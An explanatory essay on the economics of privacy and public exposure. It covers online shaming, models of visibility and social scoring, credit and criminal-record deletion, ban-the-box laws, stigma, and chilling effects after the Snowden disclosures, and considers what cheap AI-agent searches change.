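When a crowd punishes someone, nobody sets the total penalty as a court would. If 10,000 strangers each spend ten seconds telling someone that she should be ashamed, none of them has done much, but she receives 10,000 messages and her employer may receive a few hundred. The size of the penalty depends on how many people hear about the lapse, which may have little to do with how bad it was.

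Researchers call these episodes online firestorms. Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website between 2010 and 2013. Commenters who gave their real names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. The researchers suggest that people who think they are defending a norm want the credit for it. The commenters chose whether to give their names, so the study can't show that using a real name makes people more aggressive, but it is evidence against the idea that making everyone identifiable would calm a crowd down.

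Other evidence suggests that an audience encourages people to punish. William Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that users whose outraged posts had attracted likes and shares tended to express more outrage afterwards. Being seen probably also makes people more willing to vote and pay small debts because other people approve.

People who join in condemning someone online may not get the approval they expect. Across six studies, the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin showed 3,377 people offensive social-media posts with angry replies underneath, and asked what they thought of one of the people replying. Everyone saw the same reply from that person, but some saw it among many similar replies and others with only a few. When many others had joined in, participants felt more sympathy for the person under attack, so they thought worse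 of the writer and saw the reply as bullying rather than decent.

Once outrage grows past a certain size, onlookers begin to side with the offender, which undermines the lesson the outrage is meant to teach. Their sympathy may be little use to someone who has already lost a job. Sawaoka and Monin surveyed people's opinions of invented cases, so it is unclear whether sympathetic onlookers would do anything to help.

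### What lawmakers learn from conduct

Even a wise government that chose what to publicise, and how much, with better judgment than a crowd should leave people some privacy, according to a mathematical model in *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020). The government in the model makes no mistakes about who did what and publicises conduct at no cost, and the result holds even if it cares only about its citizens' welfare. The result is a useful test of the judge Richard Posner's view that the law has no more reason to protect people who hide discreditable facts than to protect fraud.

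In Ali and Bénabou's model, people contribute to a public good, such as recycling or paying taxes, because they enjoy doing good, because they think that particular good is valuable, and because they want others to think them public-spirited. Greater visibility strengthens only the last of these motives. It makes people contribute more on average, but it also makes their contributions a poorer guide to what they think is worth contributing to, which lawmakers need to know when they decide what to fund, require or forbid.

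A simplified case shows how this works. Leave out conviction, assume that everyone knows their own mind, and let

average conduct = *θ* + *x* × *μ*,

where *θ* is how much people on average value the conduct and *μ* is how much they care about their image. Lawmakers can see average conduct but not *θ* or *μ*. Suppose the variance of *θ*, a measure of how much it could differ from what lawmakers expect, is 1, and the variance of *μ* is 0.25. The variance of average conduct is then 1 + 0.25*x*², of which only the 1 comes from people's values. The share that reflects real values is

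1 ÷ (1 + 0.25*x*²).

If *μ* is 1 on average, visibility has these effects:

| Visibility (*x*) | Average gain in conduct | Share of variation that reflects real values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose a town can see what its residents recycle, and recycling turns out to be 2 units higher than the council expected. At a visibility of 0.5, the council should conclude that residents value recycling about 1.9 units more than it thought, and should perhaps build a bigger plant. At a visibility of 2, its best guess is only 1 unit, because the rest could easily come from neighbours paying more attention to what each other recycles. The council will respond too little if residents really do value recycling more, but if only their attention to each other has increased, it will build a plant they don't especially want.

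The same thing can happen to laws about private life. Ali and Bénabou point out that divorce, unmarried couples living together and homosexuality went from intense stigma to broad acceptance, while open racism and sexism went the other way. When people hide what they do or think for fear of stigma, the public seems to lawmakers to agree with the existing rules, so the rules stay in place long after most people have stopped believing in them.

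For this reason, a society whose values are changing fast should keep more privacy. The same increase in visibility adds more error to its lawmakers' estimate of *θ*. The average squared error is the variance of *θ* multiplied by the share of variation that does not reflect real values. In a stable society, where the variance of *θ* is 1, raising visibility from 0.5 to 2 increases the error from 0.06 to 0.50. In a fast-changing society, where the variance is 4, the error rises from 0.06 to 0.80. At a visibility of 2, 80% of the variation in the changing society reflects real values, compared with 50% in the stable one, but the error is still larger because *θ* varies more.

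Ali and Bénabou proved this for the case where people know their own values well, and they draw a similar conclusion for when monitoring technology is changing quickly. AI agents bring this kind of change, because nobody yet knows how much people will worry about their image when any stranger can look them up.

Lawmakers can learn from secret ballots and surveys as well as from people's conduct. In the model, the better this other information is, the more visibility they can allow. But people may be reluctant to tell a pollster something discreditable, especially if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. The scientists whom agents identified from Anthropic's edited interviews would have good reason to doubt that.

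Another objection is that visibility can change values as well as obscure them. When the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, it described couples leading "more open and public lives" and public attitudes shifting along with this. The model leaves out this kind of persuasion. However, many of those couples chose when to be open and with whom. Exposing a same-sex couple against their will in 1960 would more likely have got them fired than changed anyone's mind.

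In an extension of the model, a government does better to use fines and subsidies instead of publicity where it can. If they cost nothing to administer, the best policy uses no publicity. Fines have more predictable effects than shame, so they cause less confusion about what people really value. Real fines cost something to administer, but a city that can detect every breach cheaply, as Fresno could with its water meters, has little need to publish names.

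These conclusions follow from assumed motives. Ali and Bénabou didn't estimate visibility or the two variances for any real society, and the numbers above are invented.

### Good deeds for show

In *Digital dystopia* (2021), the economist Jean Tirole uses a similar model to study what happens when a government or company publishes ratings of people's conduct. He calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction, and doesn't argue that such ratings have already had the effects he describes. He wrote it in response to China's social credit system, under which local trials had combined records such as unpaid debts, traffic offences and good deeds into scores.

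Tirole first considers when publication helps. People do a good deed if their own satisfaction plus the gain to their reputation outweighs the sacrifice. But reputation is relative, so one person's gain is another's loss, and society benefits only if the person's satisfaction plus the benefit to others outweighs the sacrifice. Too few people therefore do the deed when the benefit to others is larger than the reputation gain, and too many do it when the benefit is smaller.

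Suppose that picking up litter benefits other people by $20 and gains the person $6 in reputation. Too few people pick up litter. If publishing their names raises the gain to $12, more will, and society is better off. Now suppose that wishing a near-stranger happy birthday online gives them $1 of pleasure and also gains the writer $6. Too many people already do it, and publishing the greetings only makes them do it more. (The dollar figures are invented, but the birthday greetings are Tirole's example.)

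The rule supports much of the case for exposure, including publishing a builder's record of cheating customers or a council's spending. The case for exposing what heronlake wrote about drinking is much weaker, because strangers gain very little from Denise looking respectable.

### Conduct that nobody publishes

Publication never covers all of a person's conduct. A rating can include charity donations, but hardly how someone treats a sick friend. The January 2020 draft of *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2020) models what happens when some conduct is public and only the people directly affected see the rest. In the model, people behave better in the public part than they would if everything were public or everything private, and worse in the private part. As the public part grows, they behave less well in both.

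Suppose people's generosity ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Doing a good deed costs a person 1, benefits someone else by 1, and gives the person satisfaction equal to their generosity. People care only about what their regular friends and colleagues think of them. If nothing is public, someone who does a good deed seems, on average, 0.5 more generous than someone who doesn't. That is enough to persuade everyone whose generosity is at least 0.5, so half of the people do good deeds.

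Now publish half of everyone's conduct. Good deeds in the public half impress everyone, including the people who deal with the person in private, so 80% do them. A private good deed now adds less, because a friend who has seen the public deeds already knows that the person isn't among the least generous fifth. It raises the friend's estimate by 0.4 instead of 0.5, and only 40% still do it. Tirole's equations give these results for other amounts of publication:

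| Share of conduct that is public | Do good deeds in public | Do good deeds in private | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| One third | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| One half | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Four fifths | 59% | 29% | 53% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

When a third of conduct is public, good public deeds take little effort and everyone performs them. As the public share grows, keeping up appearances takes more effort, and some people give up. In this case overall conduct never falls below where it started, but most of the improvement comes from making the first third public, and people who depend on private kindness do worse with each increase after that.

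An AI agent that searches the web finds only the public part of what someone does. It can find a photo of them at a charity run, but not the evenings they spent looking after a neighbour. If employers and possible partners rely on such searches, people have a reason to spend more time on visible good deeds like charity runs.

The main text of the published article omits this analysis. It also omits a result about favouritism, in which people want every friend to think of themselves as a special friend. When everyone can see how a person treats all their friends, that person can no longer pretend and does fewer favours. Both results carry less weight than the parts Tirole kept, and all of them come from models rather than measurements.

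### Scores as a means of control

The parts Tirole kept concern governments whose aims differ from their citizens'. Suppose a government gives each person a single public score, which is good only if the person pays their bills and has never joined a protest. Denise's landlord cares about bills but not about protests. If Denise goes to a protest and gets a bad score, he may turn her away because he thinks she might not pay. She therefore stays at home, although the government has never threatened her. In what Tirole calls bundling, the government uses the landlord's concern about bills to punish people for protesting.

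In the accepted text, Tirole shows that bundling reduces dissent but also makes people treat each other worse. A bad score does less harm to the reputation of someone who doesn't pay their bills, because others can't tell whether the person failed to pay or only protested. People who refuse to comply with the government can't earn a good score anyway, so they have less reason to behave well. A government will accept this worse behavior only if it cares enough about obedience. The published article adds a version with graded scores, in which a government that cares only about obedience nearly always gains from some bundling.

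Bundling works best among strangers. Family and old friends know whether Denise pays her debts, so they ignore the score. Bundling also fails if somebody else publishes her payment record separately, because the landlord would read that instead. Cheap investigation could therefore help citizens against their government. If an agent can tell the landlord for $3 that Denise has paid her rent on time for fifteen years, the official score is useless to him.

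That depends on the landlord not caring about her politics. If he does care, he can find her opinions with the same $3 search, without any score, and she may stop expressing them in public. Tirole notes that the majority in a democracy can put the same pressure on a minority whose religion or way of life it dislikes. Private companies can do something similar. When the travel site Booking.com ranks hotels, it considers whether they pay their commission on time, which doesn't matter to guests. Tirole also worries that a platform might report politicians' good work only if they do the platform favours.

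A government can go further by lowering the score of anyone who associates with people on its blacklist. In Tirole's model, citizens with good scores then avoid dissenters, including some friends. Others who don't care about earning a good score obey anyway to keep from being avoided. East Germany's secret police did something similar with paper files and informers, and friends, colleagues and even spouses stopped trusting each other. Some religious groups expect members to shun anyone the group has expelled. Tirole mentions a Pennsylvania court case about a man whose church excommunicated him for criticising its policy on excommunication.

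Punishing people for their associations can also backfire. If many people dissent, a bad score is weak evidence of anyone's character, and a citizen who avoided every dissenter would have few friends. In the model, either everyone or no one may then end up obeying, depending on what people expect others to do. Dissent is safest when it is common, so a government gains most from punishing associations while dissenters are still few.

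Tirole advises keeping divisive issues and information about whom people know out of social scores. He especially advises excluding divisive issues that whoever runs the score could benefit from. A legislature could impose these limits on an official score more easily than on private searches, which already turn up both kinds of information.

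## What does an old lapse cost once it is easy to find?

If Denise's landlord found the 2011 complaint, what she lost would depend on what he concluded from it. If he took it as a sign that she would stop paying again, he would turn her away. He might be right, and if so, landlords have been losing money for fifteen years because the complaint was hard to find. Governments have sometimes deleted old records of debts and crimes, and economists have measured who gained and who lost.

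### Hiding a lapse as a kind of fraud

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Richard Posner, then a law professor and later a judge, likened hiding discreditable facts to fraud. He argued that people "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and friends much as shops sell goods, and that someone who professes high standards while concealing a bad past gets better terms than they deserve.

Posner used the example of hidden defects in a house. The law can reasonably make an owner tell buyers about a leaking roof, because the owner spent nothing to learn of the leak and will go on noticing leaks. A company's secret formula deserves protection because few companies would pay to develop formulas that their rivals could take. By this test, Denise's unpaid rent is like the leaking roof. Posner did not want to force her to disclose it, but he wanted her landlord to be free to find out by asking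 around. He did not want the landlord to bug her phone, because people who expect eavesdroppers choose their words more carefully and communicate less well.

*The Economics of Privacy*, a survey by Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, describes a similar argument that George Stigler made in 1980. People like to publicise good facts about themselves and hide bad ones, so lenders can reasonably suspect a debtor who keeps her credit history private. If a law blocks the information, the debtor is as risky as before, and somebody else bears the cost.

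The economist Jack Hirshleifer replied that information can be worth more to the person who gets it than to society. Suppose that 100 tenants will rent 100 flats whatever happens, and that two of them will each cost their landlord $500. A landlord who spends $3 on checking an applicant avoids an expected loss of $10, and so gains $7 on average. But the two bad tenants still rent from someone, so if all 100 landlords check, they spend $300 in total and two of them still lose $500 each. Checking helps landlords as a group only if it changes something else, for instance if tenants pay what they owe because they know that landlords check, or if the riskier ones pay larger deposits.

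Hiding a lapse can also benefit other people. In a 2010 model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, keeping a stay in a drug or alcohol clinic private is better because the stigma might otherwise keep people from seeking treatment. Acquisti and colleagues call the model a rebuttal of the Chicago view. Denise's posts on the drinking forum are a similar case.

Acquisti (2023), in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, guesses that most economists today would reject Posner's view that privacy is for people with bad facts to hide. Posner also made a narrower claim that researchers can test. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act forbade credit bureaus to report bankruptcies more than fourteen years old and most other bad news more than seven years old. Posner thought this made sense only if such old information had negligible value to lenders, and he didn't believe credit bureaus would bother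 to collect worthless information.

### Bankruptcies that vanish from the file

Credit bureaus remove a bankruptcy flag after seven or ten years, depending on the type of bankruptcy. The borrower is the same person the day before the removal and the day after, so any change in how lenders treat them must come from the missing information.

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), David Musto studied the removal of bankruptcies from credit reports after ten years. Credit scores jumped, and lenders gave the former bankrupts more credit cards with higher total limits. These borrowers later fell behind on their payments more often than their scores before the removal had predicted. Lenders had therefore been right to care about a ten-year-old bankruptcy, as Posner had assumed.

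The harm to lenders and other borrowers seems to be small, though. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) covers American car loans, using records from the credit bureau TransUnion. When a bankruptcy flag disappeared, the borrower's score rose by 17 points, the interest rate on new loans fell by 0.226 percentage points, and borrowing rose by $18. On a $20,000 loan, the lower rate saves about $45 in the first year. The removals transfer about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies and reduce total welfare by about $598,000, or three cents for every dollar transferred. Posner was right that hiding the flag is inefficient, but the loss is small. Whether the rule is good depends mostly on whether it is fair to make other borrowers pay the $19 million.

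A bad credit record can do more damage outside the credit market than inside it. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) compared Swedish borrowers whose defaults stayed on file for different lengths of time. An extra year on file cut employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000, and the fall in wages was four times the fall in borrowing. More of these people became self-employed, and fewer moved. The harm fell mainly on the past defaulters who had become the most creditworthy, the people a landlord or employer would most want to recognise.

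In the United States, by contrast, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* linked bankruptcy records to tax records and found that removing a bankruptcy flag led to much more borrowing but had no effect on employment or earnings. The employment and earnings estimates were precise enough to rule out all but tiny effects. A hidden bankruptcy strongly predicted trouble with credit, but it did not predict how well someone would do at work once basic facts about the person were taken into account. American employers lost nothing by not seeing the flag, and apparently hadn't been using it much. Swedish employers may check credit files more often, or the defaults in the Swedish study may have been recent enough to worry them. Posner's comparison with selling a house assumes that the buyer needs the hidden fact, but a bankruptcy that matters to a bank may be irrelevant to a restaurant hiring a cook.

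### Convictions that vanish from the record

An expungement removes a conviction from public view. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) studied Michigan, where people had to petition a court to get one. According to Prescott and Starr's summary for the Cato Institute, the state gave them complete criminal records, with names removed, and employment information for a large sample of people with convictions, including everyone who had received an expungement by March 2014.

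Within a year of expungement, people's wages rose by more than 22% relative to their previous trend. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs, and from people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid jobs. Expungement did not seem to increase crime, because people with expunged records went on to commit very few crimes. Employers who relied on this group's records were passing over people who were less likely than the general population to break the law.

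But this group was self-selected. Only 6.5% of those legally eligible obtained an expungement within five years. Someone who fills in the forms and persuades a judge is probably more determined than most people with a conviction, and may be about to look for work anyway. Some of the 22% may therefore be due to good timing, and employers who hired people from the other 93.5% might have had a different experience.

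### Who pays when records are hidden

In the Michigan study, it is hard to find anyone who was made worse off. Larger deletions of records have hurt people, many of whom had never defaulted on anything.

In 2017 American credit bureaus removed nearly all public records other than bankruptcies, such as court judgments for unpaid debts. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose record disappeared were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debts. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where the deleted records had been common to parts where they had been rare. Lenders could no longer tell who had lost a lawsuit, and apparently became more cautious about everyone who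 resembled the people who had.

In 2012 Chile's government made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of about 2.8 million people, roughly a fifth of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) estimated each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted information. People who looked safer without it borrowed 11.8% more, and those who looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less.

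Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. If everyone belonged to one group or the other, the losers had been doing about five-sixths of the borrowing. The people whose apparent risk rose most were poorer borrowers who had never defaulted but had short credit histories, so lenders had little else to distinguish them by. Liberman and colleagues estimated that the policy made borrowers and lenders worse off overall, under several assumptions about how lenders set prices. Seth Zimmerman, one of the four researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that such policies often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

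### Banning the question

"Ban the box" laws, named for the box that applicants with a conviction had to tick, forbid employers to ask about criminal records on job application forms. Employers may usually ask later.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted such a law. They varied whether the man had a felony conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap was 43%. Agan and Starr think employers were guessing who had a record, based on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by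 race.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen compared places that adopted the laws at different times and found that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. This result is less secure because Anne Burton and David Wasser, after correcting some miscoded laws, got a similar estimate from the same survey but found no detectable effect in a much larger one.

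Expungement seems to help people with records, while banning the box seems to hurt people without them. An invented example shows why both can be true. An employer has 100 applicants from group A, 30 with a conviction, and 100 from group B, 10 with a conviction. He calls back anyone whose chance of having a conviction is below 15%.

- With the box, he calls the 70 from A and the 90 from B who have no conviction.
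- Without the box, each applicant from A has a 30% chance of a conviction and each from B has a 10% chance. He therefore calls nobody from A and everyone from B. The 70 people in A with nothing to hide lose their callbacks, and the 10 people in B with convictions gain them.
- With the box, but with two of A's 30 convictions expunged, 72 people from A appear to have no record. Only about 3% of them ever had one, so he calls all 72. The two gain and nobody loses.

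A blank form remains good evidence of a clean record if only a few records disappear, but if all of them do, it is no evidence at all, and employers fall back on race, address or age. Chile's deletion was closer to removing the criminal-record box from job applications, while Michigan's courts removed too few records for employers to notice. In *Expungement Reform in Arizona* (2021), Starr argues for making expungement automatic so that it reaches everyone who qualifies. That could shift some of the disadvantage to people who had never had a record, unless the expunged convictions were ones that employers had no good reason to care about. The low crime rates among people whose records were expunged in Michigan suggest that many might be.

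Cheap investigation reverses the effect of banning the box. An employer with an AI agent can check all 100 people in group A, so the 70 without convictions get their callbacks. This may be the best argument that losing practical obscurity helps ordinary people, because obscurity protects people with a lapse partly at the expense of others who look like them to employers.

### Would stigma fade if everyone were exposed?

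Stigma, the drop in how trustworthy others think a person is once they learn of a lapse, should depend on how common known lapses are among trustworthy people. Suppose that 20% of people are unreliable. Let *a* be the share of unreliable people who have a known lapse, and *b* the share of reliable people who have one. The chance that someone with a known lapse is unreliable is then

(0.2 × *a*) ÷ (0.2 × *a* + 0.8 × *b*).

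In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 are unreliable. If investigation is expensive, 20% of the unreliable people and 2% of the reliable ones might have a known lapse. That is 40 unreliable people and 16 reliable ones, so someone with a known lapse has a 71% chance of being unreliable. If agents then find everyone's lapses, and all of the unreliable people and 90% of the reliable ones have one, that chance falls to 200 out of 920, or about 22%, barely above the 20% for a person picked at random.

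| Unreliable people with a known lapse | Reliable people with a known lapse | Chance that someone with a known lapse is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 71% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 100% | 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 10% | 71% |

In the last row, finding every case leaves the stigma unchanged, because reliable people seldom commit a lapse such as defrauding a pensioner. The formula depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Full exposure reduces stigma for lapses that most decent people have committed and that searchers used to find mainly in people they already distrusted. Angry posts, drunken photographs and late rent are plausible examples.

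In the third row, 80 of the 1,000 people have no known lapse, and all 80 are reliable. A landlord with a hundred applicants can expect eight such people, and he may as well pick one of them. Denise would not get the flat, even though he thought hardly any worse of her than of people in general. When many people compete for one place, a little stigma can have the same effect as a lot.

A lapse should also count for less as it ages. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura followed people first arrested in New York in 1980. For the offences they examined, those who stayed out of trouble were no more likely to be arrested than other people their age after roughly four to eight years. Suppose a fresh rent case is ten times as common among unreliable tenants as among reliable ones, and that the excess over an equal rate halves every three years. After fifteen years the case is only about 1.3 times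 as common (1 + 9 ÷ 32), and the chance that a tenant with such a case is unreliable has fallen from 71% to 24%. The halving time is invented and surely varies, and Musto's bankrupts were still riskier than average after ten years. But a landlord who finds Denise's complaint in 2026 and treats it like one from last winter is making a large mistake.

### Why judgement lags

People sometimes revise their view of a lapse quickly. In 1987 Douglas Ginsburg withdrew as a nominee to the US Supreme Court after admitting that he had smoked marijuana. Four years later Clarence Thomas acknowledged having tried it, and the Senate confirmed him after hearings that focused on other matters. By then most Americans knew respectable people who had tried the drug, though opinions of the drug itself were also changing.

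Other stigmas have lasted even though the lapse is common. Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated that by 2010 about 8% of American adults, and a third of Black men, had a felony conviction, but the employers in Agan and Starr's experiment still strongly preferred applicants without one. Bernice Pescosolido and colleagues compared American surveys from 1996, 2006 and 2018 that described a person and asked whether respondents would want them as a colleague, neighbour or friend. By 2018 respondents had become more accepting of a person with depression, but not similarly more accepting of someone dependent on alcohol, so Denise could still face that stigma.

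The lag exists partly because some people's lapses become easy to find before others' do. If Denise's county scans its old case files and the next county doesn't, the landlord will find rent cases only among applicants from her county, and he may conclude that people there are worse tenants. People who write a lot online may be misjudged in the same way, because agents find their lapses far more easily than those of people who write nothing.

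Another reason is that people keep the inferences they learned when exposure was rare. A landlord who still thinks that a known lapse means a 71% chance of trouble will reject 920 of the 1,000 people in the third row of the table, and 720 of them would have been good tenants. He will notice his mistake only if it harms him. With a hundred applicants for one flat it doesn't, so he can go on making it for years. An employer who can't fill vacancies has much more reason to check whether the old rule still works.

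Correcting such a belief also takes attention that few people will give a stranger. To judge Denise's complaint fairly, the landlord would need to know how many good tenants have something similar in their past. An AI agent asked about Denise will return facts about her and probably won't mention what it would have found about the other ninety-nine.

Telling people how common something is can change what they do. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups drawn from the same neighbourhoods. Nearly nine in ten privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group, then let all the men choose between a gift card and signing up their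 wives for a job-matching service. Of the men told the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Some months later, 16% of the wives of men told the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives.

This experiment is an encouraging sign that people can learn easily, but it only weakly supports exposing individuals. The men learned what their neighbours thought from an anonymous count, without finding out how any particular neighbour had answered. A survey could likewise show that most good tenants have once been late with the rent, without revealing that Denise was one of them. The experiment also corrected a belief about other people's opinions among men who mostly already agreed, whereas a landlord who learns that late rent is common may still dislike it.

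### When software does the screening

Large employers and tenant-screening firms are better placed than a single landlord to draw the right inference, because they see thousands of applicants and can keep count. Whether they get it right depends on what they look for and what they learn afterwards.

Employers who look people up online find more than lapses. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications to more than 4,000 American employers from invented candidates whose social-media profiles, but not their résumés, revealed their religion or sexual orientation. Some employers evidently searched for them. Callback rates for the gay and straight candidates did not differ. The Muslim candidate got 13% fewer callbacks than the Christian one, a gap that could be due to chance nationally but was clear in Republican areas. An agent that searches for every applicant would give this information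 to employers who previously didn't look, including those who would use it in hiring decisions.

Having a person review the software's advice may not help much. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose candidates for interview with recommendations from a simulated AI system. When the recommendations were heavily biased towards one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. Someone who relies on a summary in this way is unlikely to ask whether a fifteen-year-old rent case matters.

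Rejected applicants seldom learn what screening software found about them. In January 2026 two job-seekers sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for large employers, alleging that it compiles reports on applicants from data they never supplied. The plaintiffs argue that these are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would entitle applicants to see them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold says it uses only what candidates and its customers provide. The Act covers reports bought from an outside company, so a win would not help someone whose prospective employer ran the search itself.

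Besides counting applicants, a firm needs to know how they turn out. If its software rejects everyone with an old rent case, the firm will never see any of them pay the rent, and its records will contain no evidence against the rule. It could test the rule by accepting a few such applicants at random and seeing whether they pay. A firm with 1,000 applicants a year that accepted 20 of these people, each with a 24% chance of costing it $500, would lose about $2,400. If the old cases turned out to be harmless, it could accept hundreds of good tenants whom it now turns away. But with plenty of other applicants to choose from, the firm would gain little, and most of the benefit would go to people like Denise, who don't pay for the software.

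## Do people hold back when they might be investigated?

If Denise had expected a landlord to read her posts about drinking one day, she might have stayed off the forum and gone without the people there who helped her stop. That would be a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being observed or punished. It can happen even if nobody is investigated, as long as people think they might be.

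The phrase covers three separate claims:

- People avoid lawful acts, such as reading about a terrorist group or looking up a clinic.
- People conform in what they say, by keeping unpopular views to themselves or repeating popular ones.
- People withdraw from groups, such as a union, a mosque or a forum for drinkers.

The evidence is best for avoidance and mixed for conformity. For withdrawal it consists mostly of individual stories.

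### Fear of the law or fear of standing out

Lawyers developed the idea of a "chilling effect" in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Supreme Court struck down laws aimed at communists and civil-rights campaigners because those laws also silenced people who had done nothing illegal. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account in 1978. Laws are vague and courts make mistakes, so people who fear punishment avoid saying even some things that are legal. Even a small chance that a prosecutor will mistake a joke for a threat can make the expected punishment outweigh the value of telling it.

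The law professor Jonathon Penney (2025) argues in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book *Chilling Effects*, that this account is too narrow. In his view, people who feel watched or threatened do what they think others would do or expect of them, because people who fit in are safer. They may not notice they are doing it. He names four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at the person, and the power of whoever is watching. Someone who faces several at once should hold back more.

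If people are afraid of a penalty, they should go quiet, then start talking again once the penalty is gone. If they are conforming, they should also more often say what they believe the majority thinks, and they may do so even when they expect no penalty.

The conformity theory is easier to fit to the facts afterwards, though. Penney says it can explain both silence and extreme speech, depending on what a person's group expects, so a researcher has to establish those expectations before running the test. Penney's further claim that evolution hardwired the tendency to conform is hard to test at all.

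### Wikipedia and Google after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described how the agency collected data from Google, Facebook and other companies. Penney's article *Chilling Effects* (2016), which has the same title as the later book, counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures. He chose articles that matched terrorism words, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media.

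The articles had more than 81 million page views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. Views dropped immediately by about a third, or by 24% without the article on Hamas, which drew a surge of readers in two of the months because of fighting in Gaza. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

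Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by 15% that June, so Penney thinks about ten percentage points of the drop remain unexplained. He then compared the 30 articles that raters considered most sensitive with articles that nobody should be afraid to read.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive articles on terrorism | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% (not statistically significant) |
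| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% (not statistically significant) |

Correcting for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next changes the first two figures to 25% and 7%. The gap that Penney attributes to surveillance is therefore between 7 and 24 points, depending on the comparison.

Interest in terrorism may also have been unusually high that spring, because two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Readers who looked up explosives afterwards would have lost interest by the summer even without Snowden's leaks, and a comparison with articles about bridges cannot rule this out. The continuing decline over the next year is harder to explain that way, but it appeared only after Penney removed the Hamas article. His data end in August 2014, and they do not show where the readers lived or whether they read about the same things elsewhere.

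The closest thing to a replication is *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), which followed Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries through 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term by how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government, a friend and others. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%, and by more in the United States than elsewhere. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell somewhat abroad but not in the United States.

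Marthews and Tucker found no similar drop around the same date in 2012, which makes a seasonal dip unlikely. The Boston bombing doesn't seem to be the cause either. The American drop was about as large when they compared only the five weeks before the disclosures with the five weeks after, and that period began more than two weeks after the bombing. Few people can have moved their searches elsewhere, because DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But Google publishes an index rather than a count, so nobody outside the company can say how many fewer searches people made.

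The estimated fall in searches became smaller as more data came in. *Privacy online*, a researcher's summary on an academic mailing list, puts it at 4% across 41 countries. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, had already called the change small but definite, and the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches were back to normal within a few months.

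According to NSA slides, Google had been part of the agency's surveillance programme since January 2009. Users changed their behaviour more than four years later, when they read about it. Marthews and Tucker say they measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of surveillance itself.

### Experiments on speaking up

Page views can show that people read less about a subject, but not that they keep their opinions to themselves. The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether people hold back their opinions in a 2016 study with 255 participants. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. Some had first seen a reminder that the government monitors the internet.

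After that reminder, participants who approved of surveillance were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing when they thought most people disagreed. The pattern was weaker among those who merely tolerated surveillance. Together, the two groups made up most of the sample. This fits conformity better than fear, since people who approve of surveillance presumably don't expect it to get them into trouble.

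The result is fragile, however, because dividing 255 people by their attitude to surveillance, and again by what they think the majority believes, leaves small groups in which patterns easily appear by chance. The participants also said only what they would do about an invented post.

Stoycheff's later experiment used a different set-up, so it is not a replication. She showed 540 Americans a website's privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. Both made people feel worse, but only the cookie notice made them less willing to express political views. Justifying the cookies on grounds of national security reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect, which suggests that fear is not the whole explanation.

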